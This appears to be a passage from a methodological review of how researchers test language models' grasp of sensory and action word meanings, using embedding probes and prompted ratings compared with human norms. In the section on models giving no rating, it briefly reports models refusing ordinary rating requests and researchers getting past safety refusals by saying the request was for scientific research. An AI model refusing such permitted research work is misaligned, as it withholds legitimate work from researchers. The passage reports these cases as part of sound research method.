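Suppose a tester randomly puts 80% of Trott and Bergen's 448 sentences in the training data. For about 99% of the remaining sentences, the training data will include at least one other sentence with the same word. The probe could then do well without using the context, by learning, for example, that markets are moderately sensory. The tester should therefore keep all four sentences for a word together, in either the training data or the test data. A probe could still score well by predicting the average for each new word, so the tester should also check whether its predictions differ in the right way among the four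 sentences.

This leaves at most 112 words for training and testing, which is very few for embeddings with a thousand or more numbers. One solution would be to train the probe on the Lancaster norms, leaving out the 112 words, and then apply it to the sentences. It would probably help to give the training words some context, since Tikhomirova and Wulff found embeddings of words alone harder to interpret. The two sets of ratings came from different groups of people, so the predictions might be too high or too low overall, but this would affect differences between sentences less.

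Bruera, Zamani and Poesio tested static and contextual models in this more demanding way, using their ratings of words in phrases, and found flaws in the models. A static model represents "open the newspaper" and "manage the newspaper" differently only if the tester combines its embeddings of the noun and the verb. This makes static models a useful baseline, because a contextual model that does no better shows no measurable benefit from the phrase.

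### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe trained to predict smell ratings might be detecting food instead. Words for food tend to have high ratings for smell, taste and the mouth, so a probe that identified food would predict all three fairly well. Training on shuffled ratings doesn't rule this out, because shuffling destroys the connection with food as well. A better check would be whether the probe can rank foods by smell, or separate smell from taste for things like soap and petrol.

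It can also be unclear whether a probe found information in the embedding or constructed it, because a flexible probe can construct information that was only indirectly present. Tikhomirova and Wulff used linear probes for this reason. The neural network in SENSE is more flexible, but averaging the ratings of nearby words also gave good results, which suggests that the network didn't need to construct much. When a linear probe fails, however, the embedding may still contain the information in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

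Tikhomirova and Wulff caution that a feature a probe can recover from an embedding won't necessarily influence what the model writes. Testing whether it does requires changing the embedding and observing the effect on the model's output. Diera and Scherp changed parts of their embeddings, which reliably shifted the probe's output for Llama 3.1 8B, but they didn't measure whether the model's own predictions changed and don't claim that they did.

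*Start Making Sense(s)* identified attention heads (components that pass information between words) that linked "lamb" to "marinated". Disabling these heads made the distances between uses of a word match people's judgments less closely, especially in the smallest Pythia model. The heads therefore help create the difference between the two uses of "lamb", but the experiment didn't test whether that difference has anything to do with taste. One could test whether a model uses sensory information by changing the embedding of "market" in "stock market" only in the direction that a probe associates with smell. If the model uses that information, words such as "stank" should become more probable later in the sentence.

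## Asking a model to give ratings itself

A tester who can't access a model's internal representations, or has no ratings to train a probe on, can ask the model for ratings directly. The tester gives the model the same instructions that people received, along with one item and one scale, and records the number it returns.

Trott compared GPT-4 with people on six sets of ratings, sending a separate request for every combination of item and scale. The Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms, with 448 sentences and 11 scales, required 4,928 requests. Each request ended with a label, such as "Relatedness:", for GPT-4 to complete in at most ten tokens. Trott set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses the next token, to 0 so that GPT-4 would choose the most probable one. For four of the six sets, Trott publicly registered the prompts and main analyses in advance, which ruled out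 trying prompts until one gave a high correlation.

A prompt of this kind for one sentence might read:

> The sentence below contains the word "market". Think about what the word means in that sentence. How strongly do you experience that meaning by smelling? Reply with one whole number from 0 (not at all) to 5 (greatly) and write nothing else.
>
> Sentence: He liked the fish market.
>
> Smell:

Trott and Bergen's raters saw the ambiguous word in bold. For a model, it is probably safer to name the word in the instructions, as here, than to mark it in the sentence. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found that models treat capitals and bold type as emphasis that affects whether a sentence fits its context. For example, "the fish MARKET" might suggest a contrast with another place that has fish.

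Sending each item separately is expensive because the model has to process the instructions every time, which accounted for about $300 of the $320 that Trott spent. But if a tester puts many words in one conversation, earlier answers can influence later ones. In the guide *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, which Trott co-wrote, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2026) suggest submitting the same list in two different orders. If the two sets of ratings correlate below about 0.96, order is probably affecting them. They also advise against using a chat website, where the tester usually can't set the temperature and hidden instructions may affect the answers.

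### Turning answers into a rating

Before a model writes a number, it assigns a probability to every possible answer. Suppose a model rates the smell of "lemon" in two sentences, with these invented probabilities:

| Answer | "She cut the lemon" | "She juggled the lemon" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Most likely answer** | 4 | 4 |
| **Weighted average** | 4.3 | 3.7 |

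The most likely answer is the same for both sentences, so using it hides the model's tendency to rate the cut lemon higher. An average weighted by the probabilities preserves the difference. If p(s) is the probability of answer *s*,

rating = Σ s·p(s) / Σ p(s).

For the cut lemon, this is 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.4, or 4.3. Dividing by the total probability matters when a company reveals only the few most likely answers, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1.

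Trott couldn't access these probabilities for GPT-4. Without them, a tester can set the temperature to 1, ask the same question several times and average the answers, which approximates the weighted average if there are enough repetitions. However, the average of five answers about the cut lemon would have a standard error of about 0.29, so using only five per sentence could easily obscure the difference of 0.6 between the two lemons.

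Both kinds of averaging help a little. Kriegmair and Wulff compared the average of five answers with a single answer at temperature 0. Averaging brought the ratings closer to people's for all ten models and on all 14 norms, but it raised the correlation by only 0.032 on average. Siew, Chang and Wong (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Valence, Arousal, Concreteness, and Humor*, tried weighting on 283 words and phrases unique to Singapore English, such as "suay" (unlucky). Weighting raised the correlations between GPT-4o's ratings and people's by 0.01 to 0.06. Averaging probably helps partly because it breaks ties, which are common when every answer is a whole number.

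The arithmetic is easy to get wrong. Models usually return the logarithms of the probabilities, which the tester has to convert back. The weights also have to match the probabilities. In the worked example by Siew and colleagues, an answer with a probability of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.4, so the result is 7.35 instead of 6.75. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues, 2025) gives a correct example from a study of metaphors. When GPT-3.5 rated how familiar "Evolution is a lottery" was, the probabilities were 0.037 for 1, 0.768 for 2 and 0.195 for 3, which gives a rating of 2.158.

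Conde and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to give whole numbers even when asked for decimals. To get finer ratings, they recommend using the weighted average if the probabilities are available, and otherwise asking for whole numbers on a wider scale, such as 1 to 100.

Newer models that write out their reasoning before answering need different settings, because a limit of ten tokens could cut them off before they reach a number. Kriegmair and Wulff turned the reasoning off in two Qwen models. They kept it short in two OpenAI models and gave those models a much higher token limit. If a tester leaves the reasoning on, the probabilities of the final answer may be less informative, because the model may already have chosen a number in its reasoning.

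### Human instructions or a tuned prompt

Trott kept the instructions written for human raters because nobody knew how changing them would bias GPT-4. Mangiaterra and colleagues also avoided tuning their prompts, so that people and models would answer the same question. Both studies still needed small changes, such as telling the model to reply only with a number. When rating the age at which people learn a word, the Glasgow raters chose from seven age bands, but Trott asked GPT-4 for the age itself and converted it afterwards.

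Conde and colleagues suggest ways to improve the prompt. Their prompt for rating concreteness includes three examples of words that should get a 1, among them "hope", and three that should get a 5, among them "blackbird". Without examples, they warn, a model may keep its ratings within a narrow range, such as 2 to 4. They also suggest defining the scale if the model might misunderstand it. They advise testers to compare prompts against human ratings rather than assume that these additions always help.

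Tuning the prompt makes sense when the goal is to get the most accurate ratings possible. For testing what a model has learned, it is better to start with the instructions given to the human raters, partly because this leaves less room for choosing a flattering result. A tester who tunes the prompt should choose it using one set of words and calculate the score on another, for the same reason as when choosing a layer. The score must also exclude any words used as examples in the prompt.

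Giving a model examples can be consistent with the instructions people received. Before rating concreteness, participants in the Singapore study saw "grasshopper" as an example of a concrete word and "theory" as an example of an abstract one. A model that gets no examples in such a case gets less guidance than the raters did.

The same study shows that leaving information out of a prompt can make a model's ratings much less similar to people's. Siew and colleagues told their raters that the words were unique to Singapore English. They then gave GPT-4o two prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned this. For valence, mentioning it raised the correlation with people's ratings from 0.40 to 0.76. Across all four scales, the gain was between 0.15 and 0.37, far more than weighting achieved. Without this information, GPT-4o may have rated a different word with the same spelling, much as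 a model given "jam" without a sentence might rate the traffic kind.

No prompt is certain to work for every scale. *To Words and Beyond* (2026) found that when models had not been trained on the task, their ratings of how memorable words and sentences are did not correlate with human data. Training on a few hundred examples generally fixed such problems. Conde and colleagues recommend checking any new procedure against human ratings of around 1,000 items.

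### When the model gives no rating

GPT-4 refused only three of Trott's requests, and Trott excluded them as planned. A model may respond to a question like "How strongly do you experience this by smelling?" by saying that an AI can't smell anything. Siew and colleagues avoided this problem by asking how a word "makes a person feel", but this changes the task from describing one's own experience to predicting other people's. That change is acceptable when testing whether a model can match human ratings, as long as the tester reports it.

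Kriegmair and Wulff instead asked again when a model didn't give a usable rating. If a number was outside the scale, they restated the limits. If they couldn't find a number in the answer, they repeated the prompt and, if that failed, raised the temperature slightly. If the model refused on safety grounds, they explained that the request was for scientific research. They lost fewer than 3% of the ratings on every norm.

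Excluding the words a model refuses to rate removes an unrepresentative group, because models are more likely to refuse certain words, such as taboo ones. Asking the model again keeps those words but gives them a different prompt from the rest. It is safest to report how many words were affected and whether leaving them out changes the score.

A model can also skip a word without indicating it, which may put every later rating in an automated list next to the wrong word. Conde and colleagues suggest asking the model to repeat each word with its rating, though they found that asking for extra information often made the ratings less accurate.

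A model can also give a rating when it should not. People in the Singapore study could say that they didn't know a word, but the prompt told GPT-4o to answer only with a number. A tester therefore can't tell whether a rating is a guess.

### Habits in using the scale

Some people avoid the ends of a rating scale and others use them freely. Models differ in the same way, but correlations mostly don't reflect this difference. In the earlier invented example, people rate the smell of the fish, flea, housing and stock markets at 4, 1, 0 and 0. A model that has learned these differences perfectly but avoids extremes might halve every rating and add 1.5, giving 3.5, 2, 1.5 and 1.5.

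The correlation is still 1, because neither halving every rating nor adding a constant changes it. But the gap between the fish market and the stock market has shrunk from four points to two, and the model seems to associate the stock market with a noticeable smell. If the model also rounds to whole numbers, its ratings become 4, 2, 2 and 2. The flea market then has the same rating as the financial markets, and the correlation falls slightly.

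It is therefore risky to compare the level of a model's ratings with that of human ratings. A tester can't conclude from such ratings that the model represents financial markets as more sensory than people do, and shouldn't mix its ratings with human ones in a single list. A shift in level can also change sensorimotor distance. If a model adds one point to every rating, the distance between (4, 2, 2) and (2, 4, 2) drops from 0.17 to 0.09.

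In the Singapore study, GPT-4o's ratings were more spread out than people's on three of the four scales. For arousal, on a nine-point scale, the standard deviation was 1.45 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for people, and GPT-4o's average was about a point lower. The human figures are averages across raters, and disagreement pulls those averages towards the middle, so the wider spread doesn't mean that GPT-4o used the extremes more than a typical person would.

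In their April 2026 study, Kriegmair and Wulff tried to separate models' general habits from real differences in how they rate particular words. They collected 74.9 million ratings of more than 100,000 words, asking each of ten models for every rating five times. They then divided the *k*-th rating of word *i* by model *j* into parts:

y_ijk = μ + τ_i + β_j + ι_ij + ε_ijk.

Here μ is the overall average, and τ_i is how far the models as a group rate word i above or below it. β_j is model j's habit of rating everything higher or lower than the other models do. ι_ij is the remaining difference specific to that model and word, and ε_ijk is random variation between repeated answers.

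On average, agreement between the models accounted for 32.1% of the variance, and differences in how particular models rated particular words accounted for 16.9%. The share from these differences ranged from 4.8% for valence to 34.0% for association with male or female behaviour, and was between 9.7% and 18.0% for the five senses tested. The models' general habits and random variation accounted for the other half or so. So when two models rate the smell of "market" differently, a single answer from each can't show whether the cause is a habit, chance or a real difference in how they rate that word.

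The method accounts for only one kind of rating habit, which is rating every word higher or lower by the same amount. If a model instead halves every difference between words, it rates a word only one point above average when the other models rate it two points above. The equation includes the missing point in ι_ij, as if it were specific to that word. Some of the 16.9% could therefore come from models using a narrower or wider range of ratings.

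The differences between models' ratings probably don't all come from how much of the scale each model uses. Kriegmair and Wulff also tried to predict each model's word-specific differences on one norm from differences on the other 13. A model's own differences predicted between 1.74 and 3.43 times as much of the variance as other models' differences did. If the models differed only in how much of the scale they used, all these differences would follow the same shared ratings, and one model's differences would predict about as well as another's.

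The easiest check for a tester who has human ratings is to report the mean and standard deviation of the human and model ratings for each scale, along with the correlation.

### Does a stated rating reflect what the model has learned?

To answer a question about language, a model needs both the relevant knowledge and the ability to report it. Hu and Levy (2023) argue in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that a wrong answer doesn't show which is missing. A tester can find out whether a model has learned that "The keys to the cabinet" needs a plural verb by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is" as the next word. Asking the model which word is likely to come next also tests its ability to report what it has learned.

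Hu and Levy compared asking models questions with reading their probabilities directly, using six models on tasks that included predicting words and judging grammar. Reading the probabilities nearly always worked at least as well as asking questions. The two methods also agreed less as the questions became less like predicting the next word. Rating a smell from 0 to 5 is very different from predicting the next word, so a poor rating doesn't prove that a model lacks the information. Weighting the answers by their probabilities doesn't solve this, because they are still answers to a question.

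The models in that study date from 2022 or earlier, and the largest of the three open ones had only 3 billion parameters. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that the extra demands of a prompted task hide more of what smaller models can do than of what larger ones can. Some of the results have since reversed in larger models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models on grammar. Those with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared probabilities, while the larger ones did better when asked. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) studied inferences from words such as "some" and found no consistent advantage for either method.

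Pasternak tested whether 17 models could tell which word in a sentence to emphasize. In an answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", for example, the emphasis belongs on the recipient, not on "book". Direct probabilities were more accurate than chance for every model, but the best result, 95.3%, came from asking Gemma 4 31B to choose between two sentences. When Pasternak marked emphasis with random symbols instead of capitals or bold, accuracy generally fell more for direct probabilities than for these choices. A model may understand unusual text that it would be unlikely to write, so direct probabilities may underestimate what it understands.

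So for large models, prompting is no longer clearly the less accurate method. But an accurate answer may still not reflect the model's own probabilities. Song and colleagues found only weak agreement between the two, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model trained from a different random starting point. Pasternak suggests that questions test something like comprehension and probabilities something like production, in which case neither is the single correct measure.

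Another difficulty is that no next-word probability corresponds to a sensory rating such as "4 out of 5 for smell". Hu and Levy accept that some questions are hard to express as probabilities, and *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) argues that prompting is sometimes the only option. A tester could compare the probability of "smell" after "He liked the fish market" and after "He liked the stock market", but the result would also depend on how often people mention smells in writing. A probe is usually the better comparison because it is trained on the ratings themselves.

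With an open-weight model, a tester can run a probe and a prompt on the same sentences and report both scores. If the probe succeeds and the prompt fails, the model probably has information that it doesn't use in its answers. If only the prompt succeeds, the probe may have been too simple, or the published ratings may have been in the model's training data. It would also help to ask the model which of two sentences gives "market" the stronger smell. In Pasternak's study, most models did better at choosing between sentences than at judging one sentence at a time, and giving a rating is closer to judging one sentence.

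Two methods can both score well but make different mistakes. Suppose each method correctly identifies the stronger smell in 90% of pairs, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will give the same answer for 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the pairs. That sounds like close agreement, but kappa, calculated on whether each answer is correct, is 0. A tester should therefore report this kappa for choices like these. For ratings, the equivalent is to put both methods on the same scale, subtract the human average from each method's rating, and correlate the errors. It also helps to list the sentences on which the two methods disagree most, since neither score alone would reveal them.

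## Which kinds of word meaning models rate as people do

When GPT-4 rates how pleasant words are, its ratings closely match people's. They match less closely when it rates how strongly people experience words through the hand and arm. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found a gap of this kind in four models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Newer models have since replaced these, but later studies have mostly tried to confirm, explain or close the same gap.

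The researchers used seven Glasgow scales, such as valence and concreteness, that aren't about a particular sense or movement, and all 11 Lancaster scales. The sensory and action comparisons covered 4,442 words that appear in both sets. The models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked them how strongly "human beings" experience each word.

GPT-4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.93 with people's average ratings for both valence and concreteness, but only 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for the hand and arm. The correlation was also low on some Glasgow scales, at 0.64 for arousal and 0.63 for dominance.

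Xu, Peng and colleagues also checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. They found no evidence of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons on the Glasgow scales (four models on seven scales), but in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for parts of the body. All six of those were for GPT-4, so much of the apparent gap on the senses and body parts comes from the three weaker models. Hearing was the only one on which GPT-4 agreed with people far less than they agreed with one another. For touch, vision and the hand and arm, it agreed with individual people slightly more than they did with one another. However, agreement between two individuals is a fairly easy standard to meet, as it was for WordSim-353.

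The researchers also compared whole profiles of ratings by calculating the distances between words from each person's ratings and from each model's, then correlating the two sets of distances. Pasta and roses both have a smell, for example, but pasta should be closer to noodles once taste and appearance count too. For OpenAI's models, the correlation was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the Glasgow scales, but about 0.21 lower for actions. For Google's models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both. The study's main finding, that agreement falls from non-sensory to sensory to action ratings, is therefore an average across models that behaved rather differently.

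### Later tests on isolated words

*Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models* reports higher correlations, partly from newer models such as GPT-4o. The researchers tested 390 words on the nine Glasgow scales, plus humour and how social a word's meaning is. They asked for each rating ten times, shuffling the word lists each time, and averaged the answers. For the more advanced models, about half the correlations exceeded 0.9. Correlations were weakest for arousal, dominance and humour.

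The same models did less well on the Lancaster scales, and they did worse on the action scales than on the sensory ones. Among the senses, they did best on taste and smell and worst on vision, which is surprising given how much people write about what things look like.

The study also tested whether models' answers vary most for the words that people disagree about. For each word, the researchers compared the standard deviation of a model's ten answers with that of the human ratings. The correlations ranged from about 0 to 0.5 across the 11 non-sensory scales and were mostly weak on the Lancaster scales. Human ratings vary largely because different people give them, whereas the models' answers varied mainly because the surrounding words changed. Setting the temperature to 0 removed only about a fifth of the variation in the GPT models' answers.

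*How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?* (Hagihara and Miyazawa, 2026) tested two versions of GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 21 scales. It used 695 words that children learn early, which Hagihara and Miyazawa expected to depend more on physical and social experience. All four models' ratings correlated with human ratings above 0.82 on concreteness, imageability and body–object interaction (how easily a person can physically interact with the thing a word names). The correlation for arousal was below 0.45 for every model, and correlations were also low for iconicity and the head scale. Those for iconicity may be low because the human raters said each word aloud before judging whether it sounded like its meaning. For comparison, Trott obtained a correlation of 0.59 for iconicity with GPT-4.

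The models agreed least with people on function words such as prepositions and conjunctions. People rated "in" as more concrete than "of", while the models gave nearly all such words low ratings. The models also rated all 695 words in a single reply, which may have made careful distinctions harder.

Smaller models can fail on easy words. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, tested eight models, six of them with between 3 and 11 billion parameters, on seven Glasgow scales and the six Lancaster senses. The models' ratings agreed clearly less with people's on the senses than on the Glasgow scales, even for GPT-4o, which did best. People gave "lemon" an average of 4.45 out of 5 for taste. GPT-4o gave it 4.49, but Google's Gemma-2-9B gave it 0.01. Gemma was presumably trained on plenty of text about how lemons taste, so its low rating looks more like a failure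 to answer the question than a gap in what it has learned.

### Words in context

Trott's GPT-4 results come from ratings in context, so they come closer to testing whether a model distinguishes a fish market from a stock market. On the Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms, the rank correlations with people were:

| Sense | Correlation | Part of the body | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch | 0.75 | Hand and arm | 0.64 |
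| Smell | 0.71 | Torso | 0.58 |
| Vision | 0.66 | Foot and leg | 0.56 |
| Hearing | 0.66 | Mouth and throat | 0.56 |
| Taste | 0.63 | Head | 0.45 |
| Interoception | 0.55 | | |

GPT-4's scores average 0.66 for the senses and 0.56 for parts of the body. On the Glasgow words with cues to their meaning, it scored 0.81 for concreteness, 0.76 for valence, 0.74 for imageability, 0.72 for age of acquisition, 0.71 for familiarity, 0.69 for size, 0.66 for arousal, 0.47 for association with male or female behaviour and 0.39 for dominance. These scores also average 0.66. With words in context, GPT-4 therefore did about as well on average on the senses as on the Glasgow scales, and did worse only on the ratings for parts of the body.

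A comparison with the results of Xu, Peng and colleagues, who also tested GPT-4, shows where the difference arises:

| Scale | Mostly words in isolation | Words in context |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Concreteness | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Imageability | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Arousal | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Dominance | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Touch | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Hand and arm | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Four of the five Glasgow scales were lower in context, by between 0.12 and 0.24, while the scales for touch and for the hand and arm hardly changed. Context may not be the reason, because Trott's Glasgow items were all ambiguous words and Trott asked about each one separately, while Xu, Peng and colleagues gave GPT-4 long lists. Still, a gap found with isolated words may not be the same size in sentences.

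As with a probe, a model could score well on the sensorimotor scales in context by learning which words are strongest overall, without using the sentences. Trott also calculated the sensorimotor distance between uses of the same word, once from GPT-4's ratings and once from people's. Comparing these distances tests more directly whether GPT-4 changes its ratings with the sentence as people do. The two sets correlated at 0.58, though even a perfect model would probably fall short of 1 because differences between uses are less reliable than the ratings themselves.

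GPT-4's relatedness ratings for pairs of word uses correlated with people's at 0.82. For isolated word pairs, its similarity ratings correlated with people's at 0.86 on SimLex-999 and 0.81 on SimVerb-3500. GPT-4's ratings matched people's more closely when it judged how alike two meanings are than when it judged how strongly people experience a meaning through a given sense.

Trott suggests that all these figures may be lower bounds, since better prompts or access to the model's probabilities could raise them. In the 2026 version of their norms, Trott and Bergen also call GPT-4's performance a plausible lower bound. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models do much better on isolated words.

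### Newer models

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated 751 isolated nouns on 14 scales, from colour and taste to morality and time, by scoring their agreement with statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion". The study used Pearson's correlation, which compares the ratings themselves instead of their order.

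Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average of 0.76. Chlapanis and colleagues compare this with 0.87, their estimate of how well the averages of two groups of raters would correlate. The human ceiling as defined earlier is the square root of 0.87, or about 0.93, so the best model had more room to improve than this comparison suggests.

The large models did best on the senses. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.89 on the five sensory scales, Claude Opus 4.6 0.87 and GPT-5.4 0.85. All three scored between 0.73 and 0.78 on emotion, morality and the other scales about inner states. Xu, Peng and colleagues found the opposite pattern in 2023. Part of the change may come from how agreement was measured. Conde, González and colleagues found that Pearson's correlation was considerably higher than the rank correlation for taste and smell, because Pearson's gives more weight to the few words with high ratings.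 But the choice of measure can't explain why models within one family differ so much, as in Gemma 3, where the model with 4 billion parameters scored −0.09 on the senses and the one with 27 billion scored 0.70.

Models still had trouble with movement. On self-motion, the only scale about movement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.58, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12, and a smaller Gemini model scored slightly below 0. Larger models weren't reliably better, and the highest score, 0.69, came from the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

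### Why movement and the senses are harder

When people disagree in their ratings, even a model that had learned everything there was to learn would score lower. Trott and Bergen's raters agreed less about actions than about the senses, and the estimated ceilings on a model's score were 0.89 for actions and 0.95 for the senses. Dividing GPT-4's averages in context by those ceilings gives 0.63 for actions and 0.69 for the senses, which narrows the gap from 0.10 to about 0.07. Disagreement could explain more of the gap, because the ceilings apply to pooled ratings and are probably too high for single scales.

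*Contextual assembly* provides some support for this, since models matched people less well on the Lancaster scales where individual ratings varied more (a correlation of −0.36). But disagreement between raters accounts for only about 13% of the differences in the models' scores, and it can't explain the results for self-motion. On all 14 of Chlapanis and colleagues' scales, the estimated correlation between two groups of raters was at least 0.75, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation with people on self-motion was only 0.12.

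Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest that models may score low on action partly because people rarely write about the movements involved in everyday things, but they didn't measure how often text mentions such movements. If the amount of text were the main factor, we would expect models to do best on vision. But in context, GPT-4 did better on touch and smell than on vision, and vision was the weakest sense in *Contextual assembly*. Taste and smell may be easier because a model, like a probe, can predict many of the ratings just by recognising food. Nearly every concrete noun names something visible, so for vision the model has to judge how visible it is.

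Xu, Peng and colleagues also suggest that people learn about actions more through their bodies than through language, so a text model would be unable to learn part of the meaning. This may explain some of what the models miss. But their scores for self-motion range from about −0.06 to 0.69, even though none of them has a body. Some questions about the body are also easy for models. All four of Hagihara and Miyazawa's models did well on body–object interaction. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.88 on an older scale about grasping, compared with 0.66 on the Lancaster scale for the hand and arm.

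The wording of the question may matter here. Someone could work out from text whether people can grasp a cup. It is stranger to ask how strongly someone "experiences" a cup by performing an action with the arm, and a model could describe correctly how people use cups and still fail to predict the rating they would choose.

The other words in a list also affect how closely a model's ratings match people's. *Contextual assembly* tested this by rearranging the Lancaster word lists. Each new list contained words that people had rated similarly for vision, along with ten words with the highest possible ratings. GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings for vision rose from 0.38 to 0.70. A similar change for the mouth raised the average correlation across four models from 0.46 to 0.59. The paper suggests that the extra words helped the models calibrate the scale. But the new lists also revealed part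 of the answer, because a model could rate a whole list high or low and be roughly right about every word in it. The experiment shows that a low correlation can depend heavily on the procedure, but it doesn't show how high the correlation would be with a fair procedure.

### Do pictures help?

If missing experience causes the gap, giving models some of that experience should narrow it. Xu, Peng and colleagues compared GPT-4 and Gemini, which had learned from both images and text, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which had learned only from text. For each of the 18 scales, they measured how strongly people's ratings correlated with their ratings for vision. The correlation was high for imageability (0.69) and near zero for taste (0.01).

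GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images, improved most over their predecessors on the scales closest to vision. Closeness to vision explained 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM 2 to Gemini. This would be expected if training on images helped. However, the newer models also differed from the older ones in many other ways, few of which the companies disclosed. Xu, Peng and colleagues describe the analysis as a pilot.

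Other comparisons give less reason to think that images help. Conde, González and colleagues found that their three models that could process images did no better on vision than the others. In the 21-model study, the text model Qwen3 8B scored 0.81 on the senses, while Qwen3-VL 8B, a related model that also takes images, scored 0.30. The two models' training differed in other ways too, so the gap doesn't show that images do harm. Still, Qwen3 8B's score shows that a fairly small model can rate sensory meaning well without them.

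### Training a model on human ratings

Another way to test whether a model lacks the information is to train it on the task and see how quickly it improves. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o-mini in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned the model, which means they continued its training on examples of the task. Each example contained a word, one of the 11 Lancaster scales and the average human rating. They used 2,358 words for training and tested the model on 1,572 others.

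Before training, the model's correlations on the test words were low, including −0.08 for vision and 0.32 for touch. After training, touch reached 0.83, and seven of the 11 scales were above 0.8. Taste was not among the seven, so at least two of the five action scales must have been. Taste improved least, from 0.36 to 0.56. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the taste ratings, which are close to 0 for nearly all words, so there is little to learn from the differences between them.

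The improvement carried over to another language. The researchers trained a second copy of GPT-4o-mini on Dutch ratings of the six senses and compared whole profiles of ratings, much as Xu, Peng and colleagues had done:

| Version of GPT-4o-mini | English words, all 11 scales | Dutch words, six senses |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Trained on English ratings | 0.72 | 0.64 |
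| Trained on Dutch ratings | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The improvement also carried over, less strongly, from the senses to actions. The copy trained on Dutch was given no action ratings, but its match with people's action profiles for English words rose from 0.11 to 0.35. The gains on individual action scales are less clear. Wu and colleagues report that the hand and arm scale rose to 0.68, but give its starting value as 0.51 in one place and 0.14 in another.

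Training on a different kind of task helped much less. A third copy, trained on 800 multiple-choice questions about perception, did no better than the original model on five of the 11 scales. Showing a model people's ratings without training it on them may not be enough either. Hagihara and Miyazawa gave their models ratings for 10% to 50% of the words and found no clear improvement on the rest.

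Wu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganised the model's representations, because the words it rated most accurately before training were not the ones it rated most accurately afterwards. But GPT-4o-mini is a closed model, so they could see only its answers. Training may have changed how the model represents words, or only how it converts what it had already learned into a rating from 0 to 5.

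A change in how the model answers seems more likely to explain most of the improvement. The training examples contained no ratings of the test words, so the model must have rated them mostly from what it learned in earlier training. Some test words may have had close relatives in the training set, which would make the task easier, but that seems unlikely to explain a rise from 0.32 to 0.83. The result is some evidence against the idea that models do badly because text lacks the information. It doesn't rule out a need for bodily experience, since people with bodies supplied the training ratings, and GPT-4o-mini had also learned from images.

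Chlapanis and colleagues found a similar mismatch inside two versions of Gemma 3. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal numbers into separate features, and looked for features whose activity followed people's ratings. On some scales, the best feature matched people's ratings more closely than the model's own answers did. That match is probably somewhat inflated, because they chose the best of many features using the same ratings they scored it on.

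### Rating a meaning and describing it

Chlapanis and colleagues also tested which aspects of a word's meaning models mention when no rating scale specifies one. They asked the 21 models to list four things that come to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The prompt gave "sympathy" as an example, with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". Another model sorted the answers into four groups: things people can sense, social situations, inner states and emotions, and verbal associations. The researchers then checked whether the nouns that brought emotions to mind for people also led the models to list emotions, and did the same for the other three groups.

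The models' responses mostly did not match people's. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average correlation with people, at 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. Larger models did no better. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions and inner states than people did, and they resembled one another more than they resembled people.

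The people in the original study answered in German and the models answered in English, which could account for some of the difference. But a second experiment used 235 abstract words from an English study and gave nearly the same result, with a best score of 0.37 against 0.92 for people. The model that sorted the answers does not seem to explain the difference either, because replacing its decisions with human ones changed the average score by only about 0.01.

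Models still come closer to the human level in rating than in listing when the words are the same. On 93 nouns that appeared in both tasks, counting only the kinds of meaning that both covered, the models' average score was 78% of the human level for rating and 32% for listing. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover these aspects of meaning when asked about them but don't bring them up as people do.

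They also describe the listing gap as specific to abstract concepts, which is harder to accept. For 119 concrete words, models scored between 0.36 and 0.53, better than for abstract words but still far below the human level, which was again 0.92.

### The case that text is enough

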